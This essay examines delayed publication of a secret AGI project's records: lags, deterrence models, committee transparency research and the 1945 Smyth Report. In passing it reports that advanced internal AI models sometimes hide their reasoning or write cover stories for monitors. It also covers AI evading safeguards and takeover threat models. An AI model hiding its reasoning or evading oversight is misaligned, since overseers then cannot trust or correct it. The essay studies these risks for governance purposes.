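# Delayed publication of an AGI project's records: time lags, automatic declassification and their effect on conduct

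## What delayed publication means for a secret AGI project

Under a delayed publication rule, a record starts out secret and becomes public on a date or after an event set in advance. The delay is called the lag, and the date or event that starts the release is called the trigger. Archives and central banks already work under such rules. An organisation building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, could adopt one, or a government could impose it. The organisation would keep its secrets while they were dangerous, but everyone in it would know that outsiders will eventually be able to read its records.

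"AGI project" here means any such organisation, public or private. The hardest case is a project that leads all others, because nobody outside it has a comparable system to check its claims against. Something close to this already exists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and that people there are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic had described one such system, Model 2, in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. A leading project also need not stay wholly private. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*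 that by June 2026 the US president was open to partial government ownership of AI companies.

### Why a leading project would keep secrets

An AGI project's most valuable asset is the file containing its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the copy can't be taken back. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government might run a single national AGI effort. It cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

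Publication could also enable misuse. A model that can help design a pathogen becomes more dangerous as more careless or hostile people can use it, and so do notes on how to get around its safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that a description of the safeguards around an internal model could help the model itself evade them, a risk that older secrecy rules never had to consider.

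The government also needs some control over what rival states learn and when. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to have plans ready for a nuclear-armed rival that threatens to attack because it thinks the project is close to a decisive advantage. The same study recommends that the US tell China if the project ever halts because of a catastrophic risk, ideally with evidence of the capability that caused the alarm. Capability figures released at the wrong moment could provoke an attack or give away information the US could have traded.

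Companies state reasons of this sort openly. Anthropic, for example, cites the danger of misuse and commercial sensitivity to explain the redactions in a 2026 report on the risks of its models. But leaders also have motives that are less flattering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, lists several in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He writes that leaders will fear a public backlash and may privately fear that someone will shut them down. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid from Congress partly because its leaders worried about losing their funding. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy protects the public or the leadership while it lasts, but opening the files later is one way to find out.

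### The case against secrecy

Kokotajlo's argument starts from the existing delay between developing a frontier capability and announcing it, which he guessed in April 2025 was typically three to nine months. Buck Shlegeris notes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post for the safety research group Redwood Research, that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten. These are only two models from one company, and Shlegeris thinks competition has since shortened the delay. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after it began using the model internally. Shlegeris expects delays to grow again if one company becomes confident of a solid lead, because it would feel less pressure to release anything. The debates Mills describes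 also suggest longer delays, though the reason people give is safety.

Outsiders see little of a secret project before its records are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge is especially limited for systems that companies use only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a developer releases a system externally.

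Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will deliberately stretch the gap while they use the system to automate their research and build stronger ones. He worries most about how few people would then be involved. Inside a silo, a few dozen staff would have to work out whether the newest AI is trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and selected people from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously and which fixes cost too much. He expects the leaders to bring in the White House even if their intentions are bad, because a president who learns of the project from a whistleblower might close it, whereas one who already knows will probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

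Kokotajlo thinks that with so few people checking, the most likely result is a misaligned AI, one with goals or constraints other than those it should have, run by people who believe it is aligned. This is partly because a system with the wrong goals may act to stop anyone from noticing. A single failure of this kind could be catastrophic if the system has wide permissions and is more capable than its overseers.

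If the AI works as intended, the same small group commands it and could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a milder temptation, in which leaders who fear a trial for earlier reckless decisions might ask their AIs how to avoid one. The prospect of later judgement ought to make people careful at the outset, but it could also make them try to keep power once they have something to hide.

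Kokotajlo used to accept the usual objection that openness feeds a race. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His argument is good when the rival is a state with a large spy service, but weaker for competing companies within one country, which probably spy on each other much less and could gain a lot from a published method. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a big shift of computing power into internal research could push competitors to speed up their own research.

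A reader's reply to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raises a different objection, that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI holds the power, whatever the public knows. If the developers inform the president, the reader argues, power moves to the president. If they try to set up a democratic process, the government may subvert it, or its result may be close to random, because no existing method accurately captures the wishes of a whole population. The objection doesn't affect the safety half of Kokotajlo's argument, since having more people examine the evidence would help regardless of who rules. It is a more serious problem for delayed publication than for immediate openness, because records published after a small group has made itself impossible to remove may have no consequences for its members.

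Hastings-Woodhouse assumes a good deal of secrecy and proposes checks inside the project. A board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would approve or refuse the training of larger models and some internal uses of them. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, auditors would check the safety work, and staff could register dissent through a proxy who keeps them anonymous. In existing agencies, fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels. Little of this would reach the public. The main exception is the findings of the Defense Department's inspector general, which by existing law go to Congress twice a year and become public within 60 days, minus anything that would threaten national security. The study does not cover concentration of power, the risk against which internal checks look weakest. The board and the auditors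 are bound by the same secrecy as the leaders they oversee, so if all of them fail together, outsiders may never find out.

Kokotajlo wants companies to keep less secret. He wants them to post the scores of their best internal models, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models, and publish an up-to-date safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. He would still keep the weights away from terrorists. Some things would therefore stay secret even under a proposal this open, and the remaining choice is whether to set a date when that secrecy ends.

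### Four kinds of record

An AGI project's records fall into four kinds, which differ in why they are sensitive and what a later reader could learn from them.

- Technical methods are the project's ways of building and training its models, including code, data recipes and failed experiments. Theft and misuse are the main reasons to hide them. Some of these secrets spoil fast: Shlegeris names three technical insights, relevant to safety, that some companies had before everyone else, and all three are now fairly public. A method for getting weapons advice out of a model could stay dangerous for much longer.
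- Safety evidence covers test results, attempts to break safeguards, incident reports and safety cases. Its value to a later reader lies in the distance between a conclusion and its grounds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had judged in February 2026 that its Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research, and the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.
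- Deliberations and decisions are the minutes, memos, votes, messages and written dissents that show who knew what, and when. Kokotajlo imagines the project arguing over whether its AIs should side with the government or with company leadership in a conflict, or whether to pay for a redesign that would make a model's thoughts readable and the model weaker. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the first test would ignite the atmosphere. He expects arguments with stakes as high, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". Much of this record would help nobody build anything, and leaders may dread its release more than any other.
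- Logs of what AI systems did hold the instructions they received, their outputs and stated reasoning, and the actions they took on computers. These are records of people too, since they show what everyone with access asked for, from grand strategy to office politics. They can also mislead. Mills' sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

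These categories overlap. A safety case may describe a training method, and a board's minutes may include excerpts from a log. Charnock and colleagues sort by subject instead (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance). That suits a report that a developer writes for outsiders, but a rule about existing papers has to cover documents that may mix these subjects.

### Other ways for outsiders to find out

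Immediate publication lets everyone, including rivals and criminals, see a record while they can still act on it, whereas confidential inspection shows it only to a few people who promise not to disclose it. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information on how the companies use them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that confidentiality can make a developer less averse to scrutiny. However, the public then has to trust the inspectors.

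Information about a secret project can also come out through leaks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to learn how capable a secret AI project's systems are. A leaker chooses what to release and when, often at some personal risk, and the project can deny it. Mills' article relies largely on what more than two dozen sources said, and readers have no minutes or test results to check their accounts against.

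Delayed publication makes records available to everyone, and once the rule is in force, it doesn't depend on a brave individual to disclose them. Its drawback is that the records appear long after the decisions were made. It also combines well with inspection. Charnock and colleagues suggest, for instance, that developers first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to their other models, then tell the public after a short delay. A rule could also require the inspectors' own reports to be published later, so that people could judge the inspectors.

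### What the promise of release would have to do

Most of the evidence comes from three American precedents. The US Army released the Smyth Report, the official account of the atomic bomb project, in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years. Classified US government records of lasting historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an approved exemption applies.

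Whether the certainty of later publication can restrain conduct that outsiders can't see now depends on what people inside the project believe when they decide how to act. If they think that someone will burn the files, or that they themselves will be dead or untouchable by the time the files open, the release can happen as promised without having changed anything they did. Late publication has other benefits, but they don't show that it restrains anyone. Historians learn from old files, a later project may avoid an earlier one's errors, and victims can use the files to prove what happened to them and claim compensation. None of this requires that anyone expected the release, since an archive that a new government opens without warning can serve historians and victims as well as one that opens on schedule.

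## How the prospect of later publication could restrain people now

Suppose someone inside an AGI project is tempted to leave a bad test result out of a safety report. Doing so brings a benefit, b, straight away. If outsiders find out, the person loses H, which could be money, liberty, a job or a good name, measured in the same units as b. For that loss to happen, a true record of the act has to exist and come out. Call the chance of that p. Somebody able to punish the person also has to be around by then, with a chance of q. And the loss is L years away, where L is the lag, so the person multiplies it by a discount factor d for each year of waiting. The expected loss is

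p × q × d^L × H

and a person who cares about nothing else will behave when this is larger than b.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for an AGI project. The table uses b = 30, H = 100 and d = 0.95, so a loss one year away counts 95% as much as the same loss today.

| Lag in years (L) | Chance of release (p) | Chance of a punisher (q) | Expected loss | Deters? |
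|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | about 62 | yes |
| 25 | 0.5 | 1 | about 14 | no |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | about 19 | no |

With a 25-year lag, the expected loss is only 28 even if release is certain. If p is 0.8 and q is 1, the longest lag that still deters is about 19 years. With a five-year lag and the same p, q must be at least about 0.48 for publication to deter.

These quantities also affect each other. A longer lag gives people more time to destroy a file, and institutions more time to lose power or interest. The rule itself may also lower p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) notes that civil servants who know people may read their papers might behave better, but might also talk instead of writing. The value of d differs from person to person. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years may not care much about a scandal five years away.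 If d is 0.7, the 62 in the top row of the table falls to 13.

### The punisher has to outlast the lag

A court, a legislature, an employer or the voters could punish misconduct that the records reveal. For a central bank, the probability q that they can still do so at publication is close to 1, because a committee that sets interest rates can't use that power to abolish the legislature. In an AGI project, some kinds of misconduct would themselves lower q.

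The rule deters a smaller offence, such as hiding the test result, but does almost nothing to deter a larger one, such as a plot to use the project's AI to take over the government. In this example, the plotters would lose three times as much if punished, so H is 300, but success is likely enough that q is only 0.05. With a five-year lag and p at 0.8, their expected loss is about 9, against 62 for the person who hid the test result. The benefit of the plot is also far larger. Kant made the general point in 1795, when he wrote that a ruler with irresistible power can announce that rebels will die because "he need not fear vitiating his own purpose by publishing his maxims".

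People who have already done something wrong also have a reason to lower q. In the example, the person who hid the test result would save 43 units by cutting q from 1 to 0.3. Kokotajlo described this danger, in which leaders who fear a trial ask their AIs how to avoid one.

The rule may still restrain people below the leader. A takeover needs engineers and security staff, who can't be sure that it will succeed or that the winners will protect them, so their estimate of q may be much higher than the leader's. One person's refusal to help might stop the takeover. This protection weakens as AI systems take over the staff's work, because the leader then needs fewer people to cooperate.

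### Careers as the penalty

When records are published after a few years, the most likely penalty is professional. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, expect the five-year lag on US central bank transcripts to work mainly through career concerns, meaning that people care what future employers, peers or the public will think of their ability or conduct. A good reputation may lead to a better job, or a person may simply enjoy being thought an expert. The hoped-for result is a discipline effect, in which people prepare and behave better because they know others will later judge them by the record.

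The standard model is one that the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1999. A person of unknown ability produces results that depend on ability, effort and luck. Outsiders can't see the effort, but they see the results and revise their estimate of the person's ability. Working harder today therefore makes the person look more able for years. Hansen and colleagues give the formula for how much effort this produces:

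g′(a) = Σ β^s × h_e / (h_t + s × h_e), summed over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on

On the left, a is the person's effort in period t and g is what that effort costs them, so g′(a) is the cost of a little more effort. This marginal cost rises with effort, so a larger sum on the right means the person works harder. On the right, s is the number of periods after t, and β is the discount factor, like d above. h_t is the precision of outsiders' existing beliefs about the person's ability, and h_e is the precision of one period's results as evidence of it. Precision is high when there is little noise. The fraction is the weight that today's results will have in the outsiders' estimate s periods from now. It gets smaller as newer results come in.

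Hansen and colleagues treat publication as an increase in h_e, which raises every term in the sum. They take effort on the FOMC to be the time members spend studying the economy between meetings; in an AGI project, it could be the time a reviewer spends checking a safety case. They conclude that publication should matter most to people early in their careers, for whom h_t is low. That follows if outsiders could see almost nothing before, as with a secret project, but not always if they could already see a lot. In that case, outsiders who know next to nothing about a newcomer may already give even noisy results nearly full weight, so making the results more precise adds little.

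Now suppose that every record comes out L periods late. Today's results then start to affect the person's reputation L periods later. By then, outsiders have seen as many of the person's records as they would have at the same stage without a lag, so the fractions stay the same. The discount on each fraction changes from β^s to β^(L+s), so the lag multiplies the whole sum by β^L. If β is 0.95 a year, a five-year lag leaves 77% of the incentive and a 25-year lag leaves 28%.

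This assumes that outsiders get no other evidence about the person in the meantime and that the person never retires. Other evidence would make the old record count for less when it appears. Retirement cuts off the later terms of the sum. If h_t and h_e are equal and the person has ten years left to work, a five-year lag removes about 40% of the incentive instead of 23%, and a ten-year lag removes all of it. Senior people tend to make the biggest decisions and to be closest to retirement, so they are the first to lose the incentive as the lag grows.

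### How publication can make advice worse

The opposite danger is a conformity effect, in which people voice less doubt and dissent because others will later judge them by the record. In its 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, the US Supreme Court observed that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, works out when this would happen. Prat considers only an expert's incentives, leaving aside the usual reason for secrecy, that rivals or enemies could use the information. The effect depends on whether outsiders see what the expert did or only how it turned out.

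Prat's example is abstract, but it fits a reviewer who has to say whether a system has a fault. Half of all systems have one. Half of all reviewers are good, but nobody knows which, including the reviewers. A good reviewer always spots a fault but guesses at random on a sound system, while a bad reviewer guesses at random on every system.

If outsiders learn only whether the reviewer was right, a reviewer does best by reporting honestly, and the report will be right five times in eight. If outsiders also see the report, reviewers stop reporting honestly. A reviewer who wrongly says "no fault" must be a bad one, since good reviewers never miss a fault, while one who raises a false alarm looks no worse than average. Whatever the truth is, reporting a fault is never worse for a reviewer's reputation than reporting none, so every reviewer reports one. The reports are then right only half the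 time, and outsiders learn nothing about which reviewers are good.

This happens because one answer is so much better for a reviewer's reputation than the other. If good reviewers raised a false alarm on at most a quarter of sound systems, reviewers could still report honestly when their reports will be published. In Prat's model, the bias is towards whatever people expect an able expert to say. In a company racing to build AGI, that could be "no fault", so publication may not produce the bias towards false alarms that might seem welcome in safety work.

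Prat also considers cases where outsiders may never see the outcome. The more likely they are to see it, the more they can see of the decision without causing conformity, because experts who bend their advice risk being proved wrong. Prat concludes that nobody should reveal a decision before its results are visible. Sweden already does something similar by releasing the working papers behind a public decision only when the government carries it out. This is a good argument for delaying publication, and perhaps for waiting until results are known. But a delay wouldn't always prevent conformity, because the reviewers in the example conform even when outsiders are certain to see the outcome.

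Outcomes can mislead as well. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that revealing them can do harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, because it can push an expert towards whichever answer is most likely to be right. A reviewer who thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe will usually look good after approving it. But approval is a bad decision if a disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as a safe release would do good.

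*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models a committee of two experts who must both agree before a risky project goes ahead. A competent expert always judges the project correctly, so any disagreement proves that at least one of them isn't competent. Both therefore have a reason to appear to agree. Going ahead also looks better than refusing, because a refusal might mean that they disagreed. If each has an even chance of being competent and both vote honestly, outsiders should put that chance at 60% after the project goes ahead and 45% after it's refused. Experts who care enough about their reputations will sometimes approve a project that they disagree about, even though they ought to reject it.

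Visser and Swank compare this with the American decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Arthur Schlesinger, who attended the White House meetings, later admitted that he held back objections because he feared that a college professor would seem presumptuous among the heads of major institutions. He was worried about what the others in the room would think of him, and keeping the discussions secret from the public did not ease that worry.

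Visser and Swank model a committee whose decision is visible to outsiders but whose discussion is not, and suggest that more openness may make members even less willing to show their differences. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank and Visser, 2008) predicts that committees required to publish transcripts will hold private pre-meetings.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Renes and Visser (2024), *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, reports a laboratory experiment in which half the subjects sat on two-person committees and the other half rated the members' ability. Raters did think better of committees that chose the risky option, but committees whose pay depended on the ratings approved bad projects no more often than the others did. Raters also learned considerably more about members' ability when members could add a statement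 about how confident they were, although in theory such statements should be worthless if members care about their ratings. This is mildly encouraging for publishing deliberations, but Renes and Visser also describe an earlier experiment in which transparency stifled discussion and made members unwilling to change their minds. Neither experiment involved a delay of years before publication.

People who know how good their own judgement is may go against expectations instead of conforming. Hansen and colleagues explain that someone who knows their information is poor can gain by doing something unexpected, because it makes them look smart. They cite Gilat Levy's finding that committee members who know their own expertise vote against expectations more often when outsiders can see their votes. Levy's *Decision making in committees* (2007) also describes a different distortion caused by secret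 votes. If outsiders see only the group's decision, members lean further towards the option that the voting rule already favours. For example, they vote against a reform more often when it needs a supermajority. Publishing each member's vote removes this effect, although a secret vote under the right rule may lead to even better decisions. For an AGI project's safety board, this suggests that secret votes would make halts to training runs rarer if a halt required a supermajority. That assumes outsiders could see what the board decided, which they often couldn't in a secret project.

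A longer lag weakens both the conformity effect and the discipline effect, because both depend on the person's future reputation. Hansen and colleagues found signs of both effects at the FOMC. A lag does not reduce pressure from colleagues. Someone who objects to a decision may suffer for it the next day, while any credit for having been right comes only when the records are published. A long lag could therefore discourage dissent by making that credit too distant to matter.

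### History, conscience and the law

H is a sum of different losses, some of which last longer than a career. People can care about their reputation with historians after they retire, and even if they expect to die before the file opens. This concern probably restrains leaders more than staff, because historians will write about the head of an AGI project and may never notice the engineer who deleted a log. It does not restrain people who expect history to approve of them. A leader who believes that seizing power will save the world from somebody worse might look forward to publication.

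People can follow their conscience without expecting publication, though expecting a reader may make them examine their reasons more carefully. Kant proposed a standard of this kind for politics: an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The standard is hypothetical, so nobody has to publish anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it has a weakness because the result depends on how broadly people state the principle. A person could describe the same act as "mislead the board about this test," which would fail, or "keep details confidential when disclosure would do harm," which would probably pass.

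Criminal punishment may be the largest part of H for a serious offence, but the time limit for prosecution can expire before the records are published. In the US, the general limit for federal crimes is five years from the offence, with longer limits or none for some crimes. If a record were published after five years, prosecutors would often receive it just as their time to bring charges ran out. They could demand secret records earlier, but they would need some reason to suspect a crime. Legislators could fix this by having the time limit start at publication, provided they changed the law before the old limit expired.

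### Whether judging a secret afterwards is enough

Another argument for delayed publication is that secrecy may be democratically acceptable if citizens can judge it later. Discussions usually start with Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) and *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which Thompson wrote with Amy Gutmann. Thompson argues that some policies would fail if they were public, yet citizens might consent to them if they had the chance. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, identifies two conditions in Thompson's essay. The secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the public can debate the decision to keep something secret even though it can't see the secret.

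Delayed publication can meet the publicity condition if the public debates the rule in advance, including which records it covers, how long the lag is and who can extend it. A project whose existence is secret can't meet the condition, because the public doesn't know there is anything to debate. Mokrosinska thinks Thompson's appeal to necessity may rest on hypothetical consent, a guess about what citizens would have agreed to. Once the files are open, citizens can say whether they would have agreed.

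Colaresi (2012) argues in *A Boom with Review* that oversight after the fact makes democracies better at foreign policy. The relevant institutions include legislative oversight, a free press and freedom of information laws that cover national security. This argument supports delayed publication where these institutions survive, but an AGI project might be able to weaken them before its records are published.

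Institutions that survive must also use the records they receive. In the dissertation *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) finds that disclosure alone often fails to deliver what its supporters promise. Bruno wants people whose role is to challenge unjustified secrecy, and stresses that someone has to interpret the information. In the formula, q is low if nobody reads the file, or if no reader both understands it and wants to act.

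The most serious objection is that some acts can't be corrected afterwards. Voters who dislike an old interest rate decision can demand a different policy, but they can't get stolen model weights back or revive the victims of an attack. Later publication could still deter people from causing such harm, as long as someone can punish them. But if the act is a successful seizure of power, the public can neither correct it nor punish those responsible.

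Gambles with everyone's lives are even harder to deter. If the first atomic test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to read the physicists' calculations. Later readers can judge such a gamble only if the disaster didn't happen, and they may then forgive it for that reason. The prospect of publication would discourage such gambles only if people expected later readers to punish them for a reckless risk that happened to do no harm.

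## The Smyth Report of 1945: an official account released after the bomb was used

In 1944, more than a year before they had a working weapon, the Manhattan Project's leaders commissioned an official account that they could publish once the United States had used the atomic bomb. The War Department released this account, known as the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The historian Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, could think of no other secret weapon whose history came out within days of its first use. The release depended on an event rather than a date, and it gave the public the project's own history of itself while the project's files stayed closed.

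### Why the leaders chose an event

Henry DeWolf Smyth chaired Princeton's physics department and worked part-time at the project's Chicago laboratory. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, written in 1962, he recalled discussing a public report in autumn 1943, first with the physicist Arthur Compton and then with James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who coordinated American war research, exchanged letters about the idea in March 1944. By his account, Smyth was asked to write the report that same month, and General Leslie Groves, the project's director, sent him a formal letter in April.

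In a letter of 19 September 1944, Bush and Conant told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that after the first use of an atomic weapon it would be "essential to release to the public information about these bombs", in the form of a fairly detailed history that credited individual scientists. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* quotes the letter.

The Smyth Report was part of a wider publicity plan for the period between the bomb's first use and the passing of laws to govern it. Officials drafted statements for the president and hired a *New York Times* reporter, William Laurence, to write articles that other newspapers could copy. They also planned for the possibility that the war would end before anyone used the bomb. According to Jones's *Manhattan* (1985), Groves held back the president's prepared statement until he had confirmation of heavy damage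 at Hiroshima, because an overstatement might have weakened its effect on the Japanese. The White House released it at 11 a.m. on 6 August.

Tying the report's release to the bomb's use made sense because using the bomb would itself reveal the most valuable secret. Scientists around the world already knew in 1940 that a chain reaction in uranium might explode but, as Smyth pointed out, they didn't know whether anyone could turn this into a practical weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it was possible. After that, the basic facts were of much less use to rivals, while voters had much more need of them. Before the bombing, even the title was too revealing, so staff were supposed to stamp "Atomic Bombs" on the blank covers at the last moment. In the rush they forgot, which left the book with only its very long subtitle.

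The bomb's use gave the government an occasion to publish the report, but the government could still decide not to. Smyth recalled that the whole time he was writing, nobody was sure the report would ever appear. The officials who would decide whether to publish it were also advising the president on whether to use the bomb.

### Smyth's reason and Groves's reason

In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth (1945) argued that citizens bear the final responsibility for national policy and can't exercise it wisely without information. He didn't expect the average citizen to understand how an atomic bomb works, so he wrote for scientists and engineers, who could explain it to everyone else.

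Groves gave a different reason in the foreword. He wrote that the book contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. People who had worked on the project, around 500,000 by Wellerstein's estimate, could talk about whatever was in the book and had to treat the rest as secret. Groves feared that without a clear boundary they would give away the secrets piece by piece.

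Groves had tried to keep all news of Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, out of the local press, but reporters dug up a lot of information anyway. When reporters received even a small official story, they tended to file it and move on. Groves also wanted Smyth to name more people, since scientists and contractors who felt overlooked might reveal secrets when they claimed credit after the war.

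The two reasons are compatible, and Smyth was struck that people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and people who wanted to reveal as little as possible had backed the same report. But for Smyth's purpose the report succeeded if the public understood enough to make decisions, while for Groves's it succeeded if nobody revealed more than it did.

### What the rules allowed

Smyth first meant to write a complete account and take out the secrets later. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, traces the cuts through Smyth's letters to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. By February 1945 Smyth had already left out nearly all the numerical constants. In April he told Oppenheimer that he would also have to cut the discussion of ordnance (the engineering of the weapon itself), the metallurgy of plutonium and some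 of the chemistry. Groves reasoned that an ordinary scientist couldn't repeat this work without materials that only the project had. The report could still cover nuclear physics.

Groves, Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, turned this approach into rules that spring. Groves sent Smyth a written version on 21 May. A piece of information had to be both useful and safe:

- It was useful if it was important for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or if it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
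- It was safe if competent scientists generally knew it already, or could work it out once they knew that the project had succeeded. It was also safe if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a team of fifteen, with at most five senior members, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Tolman checked the final draft against these rules paragraph by paragraph. The editors were still adjusting the wording on 31 July, when they replaced "can" with "will surely" in a reference to what scientists could deduce.

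The rules were a sensible way to protect technical secrets. They put the burden of justification on whoever wanted to publish a fact, and they took account of what a rival could learn from the bomb's success alone. But they only permitted Smyth to include material, and did not require anyone to include a mistake, a disagreement or the reasons for a decision, even if it was safe to publish.

One deletion suggests that material was cut for reasons other than security. Smyth's draft criticized the choice of the Los Alamos site and included similar comments in other chapters. Groves and Conant's review removed the comment about Los Alamos. Wellerstein guesses that it concerned the laboratory's remoteness. If he is right, it probably wouldn't have helped anyone build a bomb.

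### The decision to publish

Stimson still had doubts about publication on 1 August 1945. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reproduces his diary entry for that day, which describes a draft of about 200 pages, too long for him to read. He wrote that the aim was to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists" after the bomb's first use. He and his advisers would have much preferred to publish nothing if they could have been sure of preventing such statements. They couldn't, and Groves, whom Stimson thought very conservative, had concluded that a careful official statement was the lesser evil.

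The next day Stimson held a two-hour meeting at which Groves and Conant tried to reassure him that the report would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain was a partner in the bomb project, so its representatives attended too. James Chadwick, who led the British scientific mission, couldn't understand why the Americans wanted to publish the report, and reading the manuscript alarmed him. Groves and Conant persuaded him that an official account might be needed to protect the secrets that mattered most. Wellerstein says more bluntly that the British gave way under pressure.

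President Truman heard the arguments on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. As Bush remembered it, Truman stared at the ceiling, said "I regret that I have to make decisions such as this", and then told them to release the report. Journalists received copies on 11 August for publication the next day.

Stimson's diary suggests that publication depended on the scientists' ability to speak for themselves. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and its leaders couldn't hope to keep them all quiet once the newspapers had the story. If only a few dozen people knew the important facts about an AGI project, as Kokotajlo fears, its leaders would be under much less pressure to publish and might decide to release nothing.

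### A history of physicists

The report was accurate in what it covered, but its omissions gave readers a lopsided picture. It gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. The chapter on Los Alamos covered little after April 1943 and omitted implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives crush the plutonium. Smyth explained the principle and some basic calculations of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium by passing a gas through porous barriers. He left out how to make the barriers and that engineers had coated the equipment in nickel to stop the gas from corroding it.

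The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz examined the report's original drafts for a 2008 dissertation. According to Wellerstein, she argues that the report emphasized physics because basic physics was the easiest part to release safely and because Smyth, a physicist, found it the most interesting. She also argues that later histories copied this emphasis, so people still think of the bomb as the work of physicists. The physics divisions made up only about 20% of the staff at Los Alamos in August 1944, against 22% for chemistry and 28% for engineering and ordnance. Wellerstein accepts both explanations but thinks other readers of the dissertation have underrated the second. Physicists held many of the top positions, and they sincerely regarded fission as the central part of the project.

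Jimena Canales, another historian of science, proposed a more sinister explanation in *The Atlantic* in April 2017. She argued that the report played down chemistry so that the public wouldn't associate the bomb with poison gas, which people had hated since the First World War. Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical weapons in that war, and some of the project's Chicago scientists had opposed using the bomb partly because people might see it as a similar weapon. Wellerstein replies that no document connects these worries to the report, although its drafting is unusually well documented. The timing doesn't fit either, because the text was essentially final by 31 July and Groves's efforts to deny Japanese reports of radiation sickness began in late August.

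Wellerstein's argument is stronger, but an episode he mentions shows how easily the project could change its own history. On 8 August the *New York Times* carried a scientist's mistaken claim that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. The copies of the Smyth Report that journalists received three days later included several new sentences explaining that little radioactivity would reach the ground because the bomb had exploded high in the air.

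Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calls the report misinformation. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, objected in a published reply that the report's contents were true and that its purpose was to show where secrecy began. "Misinformation" seems too strong for a book whose preface admits to many omissions. In the chapter on the bomb, Smyth also warned that security prevented him from discussing many of the most important parts of the work. But a general warning doesn't tell readers which parts are missing, and most readers had no way to see that the engineering was harder than the physics.

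### What the Soviet programme and Congress did with it

Soviet officials had typeset a Russian translation of the report by mid-November 1945 and printed about 30,000 copies. Their scientists sometimes consulted it when they ran into a problem. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French bomb programme, later explained that even basic principles were valuable because they showed which approaches could work and saved a newcomer from exploring the others. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new US Atomic Energy Commission, called the report's publication a serious breach of security.

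Nobody knows how much time the Soviet Union saved, and Smyth thought it could not be estimated. He also thought that the report and the spies both mattered less than the certainty that a bomb was possible. As the report's author, he had an interest in playing down its importance. But von Hippel notes that the spies Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which was far more than any reader could have learned from the report.

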